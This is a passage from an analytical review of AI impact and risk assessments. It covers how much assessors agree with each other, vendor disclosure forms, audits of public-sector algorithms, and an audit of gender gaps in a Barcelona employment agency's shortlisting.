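The researchers noticed that people's own ideas were more often about long-term effects on society, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or could not do. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". People in the assisted chatbot teams also felt less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable recommending it to a friend. They had thought of more mitigations, so some reassurance was reasonable, but nobody had built any of them yet.

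### Whether different assessors agree

If two careful assessors give the same system very different ratings, the result depends on whom the organisation asked. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured how much assessors disagree, using 120 fictional extracts from technical files, written by a language model. Each extract went to three of six people with legal training, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the EU AI Act.

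The reviewers' agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Much of the disagreement came from two reviewers, one consistently harsh and the other lenient. Without them, the figure would have been 0.786. The widest split was over a credit-scoring system and Article 9, which covers risk management, where one reviewer gave a 1 and the other two gave a 5.

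The researchers then gave the same task to ten language models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the median on 54% of the extracts. A good score means that a model agrees with the middle reviewer, who may be wrong. The median for the credit-scoring system was 5, so a model that rated it 5 would match perfectly, although one of the three lawyers thought the system very probably broke the law.

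Two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had the narrower task of rating 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 97%. The second figure is less impressive given that two people choosing ratings at random on this scale would be within one level 62.5% of the time. A one-level difference can also matter a great deal when the level determines the safeguards, as in Canada's questionnaire. The assessors disagreed most when documents described a control but contained no proof that it was operating. Asking for that proof would probably help more than redefining the levels.

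Forecasts about AI in general are even harder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the typical estimate of expected harm was "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They agreed more about who was highly vulnerable and who had the main responsibility. An assessor may therefore get more consistent answers by asking who could be hurt than by asking how likely a disaster is.

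Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, mostly blame subjective ratings when AI risk assessments fail. They argue that teams under pressure to release a product tend to underestimate its risks. They cite failures such as Zillow's house-pricing algorithm, which led to losses of $304 million. But they don't show what Zillow's assessors had predicted, or that a different scoring method would have changed the prediction.

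Murphy and Matthews propose replacing general questions with 64 observable factors. An assessor would check whether anyone had tested a system for bias and how varied the people it affects are, instead of guessing how likely the system is to be biased. This would make ratings easier for others to dispute. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether the method improves assessments or reduces incidents.

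The formula also brings back the problem it is meant to solve. It multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, then multiplies the result by 1 minus a fifth of the rating for how effective the controls are. If a transplant system has the highest ratings for likelihood and impact, their product is 25. An assessor who rates its controls 4 out of 5 gets a score of 5. A more optimistic assessor who rates them 5 out of 5 gets zero, so one subjective judgment can cancel out the highest possible risk rating.

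### How organisations do it in practice

For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 people in 17 countries who carry out, oversee or advise on these assessments. Few followed an established method closely. Organisations often adapted their own procedures, rarely considered trade-offs between aims of protection, and tended to neglect the interests of the people whose data they held. Some interviewees feared "assessment fatigue" if the EU's new fundamental rights assessment were added to the existing data protection assessment.

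The researchers found participants through professional contacts, and 19 of the 26 were in Europe, so the interviews cannot show how common these habits are. People who agree to an hour's interview about privacy assessments may also take them more seriously than most. That makes their criticism more credible, since they had little to gain from making their own profession look careless.

Deployers also depend on what vendors tell them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions for companies that want to sell AI to public agencies. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 9 people from vendors and 10 from public agencies. Agencies wanted to use the answers to check risks before buying, but vendors often saw the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation.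 Many answers lacked the detail about design, testing and governance that an agency would need.

The vendors' attitude is understandable. They must submit a FactSheet to join the coalition, which checks mainly whether FactSheets are complete and publishes many of them in a searchable register. A company that admitted a high error rate for older applicants would reveal it to competitors as well as customers. Because the study covers only vendors that completed the form, the market as a whole may be less open. Kuehnert and colleagues think FactSheets are still useful for starting a conversation. A city could use one to decide what to ask next, then demand test results in private before signing a contract.

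### Whether designs change

The clearest example of a design change in the studies of forms is the intern's plan to redesign technology for blind people, which had not been carried out. Two real projects did change. Amsterdam retrained and then withdrew its welfare model after testing it, and San José dropped a plan to detect lived-in vehicles, though the press probably influenced that decision more than the assessment did. These cases don't show how often assessments lead to changes, because researchers and journalists are more likely to write about projects where something changed.

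Many systems may never receive an independent evaluation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, cite 234 documented algorithms in Latin America's public sector, though there is little public information on which are in use. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Even if each had covered a different system on the Latin American list, they would have reached less than 9% of it, and several tested commercial services in India instead.

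The true number could be higher because some work is unpublished. Galdon Clavell's firm, Eticas, audited a national system in Latin America that used 280 pieces of data to score 3.9 million children for their risk of abuse or neglect. Eticas concluded that, in practice, the model detected poverty. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the report never became public, so parents and journalists could not use it to demand changes.

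Eticas also carried out 13 "light-touch" assessments in Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific with GIZ, Germany's development agency. The systems were for areas such as farming, disaster response and access to energy. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that all their evaluations found room for improvement and produced recommendations. This suggests that even a limited assessment can find problems, but it doesn't show that the systems were changed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, which would also bring work to firms like Eticas.

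A case from Buenos Aires shows that the effect of an examination can depend heavily on who has the power to act on it. Civil society groups challenged the city's facial recognition system, which the law allowed only for finding fugitives. A court ordered technical examinations, which showed that the system had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives. The case ended with a ruling that the system was unconstitutional. The examinations came after the harm, but they had a court's authority, which few impact assessments have.

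### What only appeared in use

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. An agency employee turns a vacancy into search terms, reviews the profiles the platform returns and sends a shortlist to the employer. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

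Overall, the process looked fair to women, who were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. (The second figure is less certain, because the agency does not systematically collect results from employers.) But the shortlists looked different for different kinds of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
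| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

A US guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though EU law sets no such threshold. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

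An assessor could have foreseen part of this before the agency used the platform. Anyone could see from the search options that staff could filter candidates by sex and age. The agency kept no record of search terms or of why staff rejected people, and the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked. From this, an assessor could have predicted that the agency would be unable to detect discrimination or find its cause. The assessor could also have compared registered candidates with the city's workforce and asked why older people were underrepresented.

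It would have been much harder to predict that the gap between women and men would be concentrated in full-time and better-paid jobs. The agency could reasonably have worried about sex discrimination in general, but it needed records of actual shortlists, broken down by type of job, to find where the gap was. Amsterdam was similarly surprised when a model that looked fair in tests became biased in the opposite direction during the pilot.

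The audit had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of the records did not include the candidate's sex. Galdón-Clavell therefore does not claim to know whether the platform, the staff or differences between candidates caused the gaps. The auditor could have answered more of that question if the agency had decided before launch to record search terms and reasons for rejection. Planning what to record may be one of the most useful parts of a pre-deployment assessment, since nobody can recover those reasons five years later.

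### Whether fewer people come to harm

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the share of candidates shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%. If both sexes' chances had halved, the gap would have been about 3.25 points, so something else probably helped to narrow it, though the records show no deliberate attempt to do so.

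If Barcelona Activa had introduced an impact assessment in 2019, its managers could easily have credited the assessment with an improvement that was happening anyway. A study that compares harm before and after an assessment therefore needs to include similar organisations that did not do one. The studies of interns, students and workshops do not provide this comparison, because none of them followed a product into use and counted the people it harmed.

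Such a comparison needs many cases. Suppose 5% of benefit claimants wrongly lose money in towns without an assessment and 4% in towns with one. With 1,000 claimants in each group, that is 50 people against 40, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 20,000 in each, it is 1,000 against 800, which is far less likely to be due to chance. Researchers would also need many towns, because one badly run welfare office could otherwise distort the result.

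From December 2027, public employment agencies in the EU that use high-risk AI to shortlist people will need a fundamental rights impact assessment, while most private recruiters using the same software will not. Researchers could test the effect of the assessments by comparing how the gaps between groups change at each. If the gap narrowed by three points at public agencies and by two at private recruiters, the assessments might explain the extra point, unless something else changed at public agencies at the same time. Both would have to start keeping records of their searches and rejections before the requirement takes effect.
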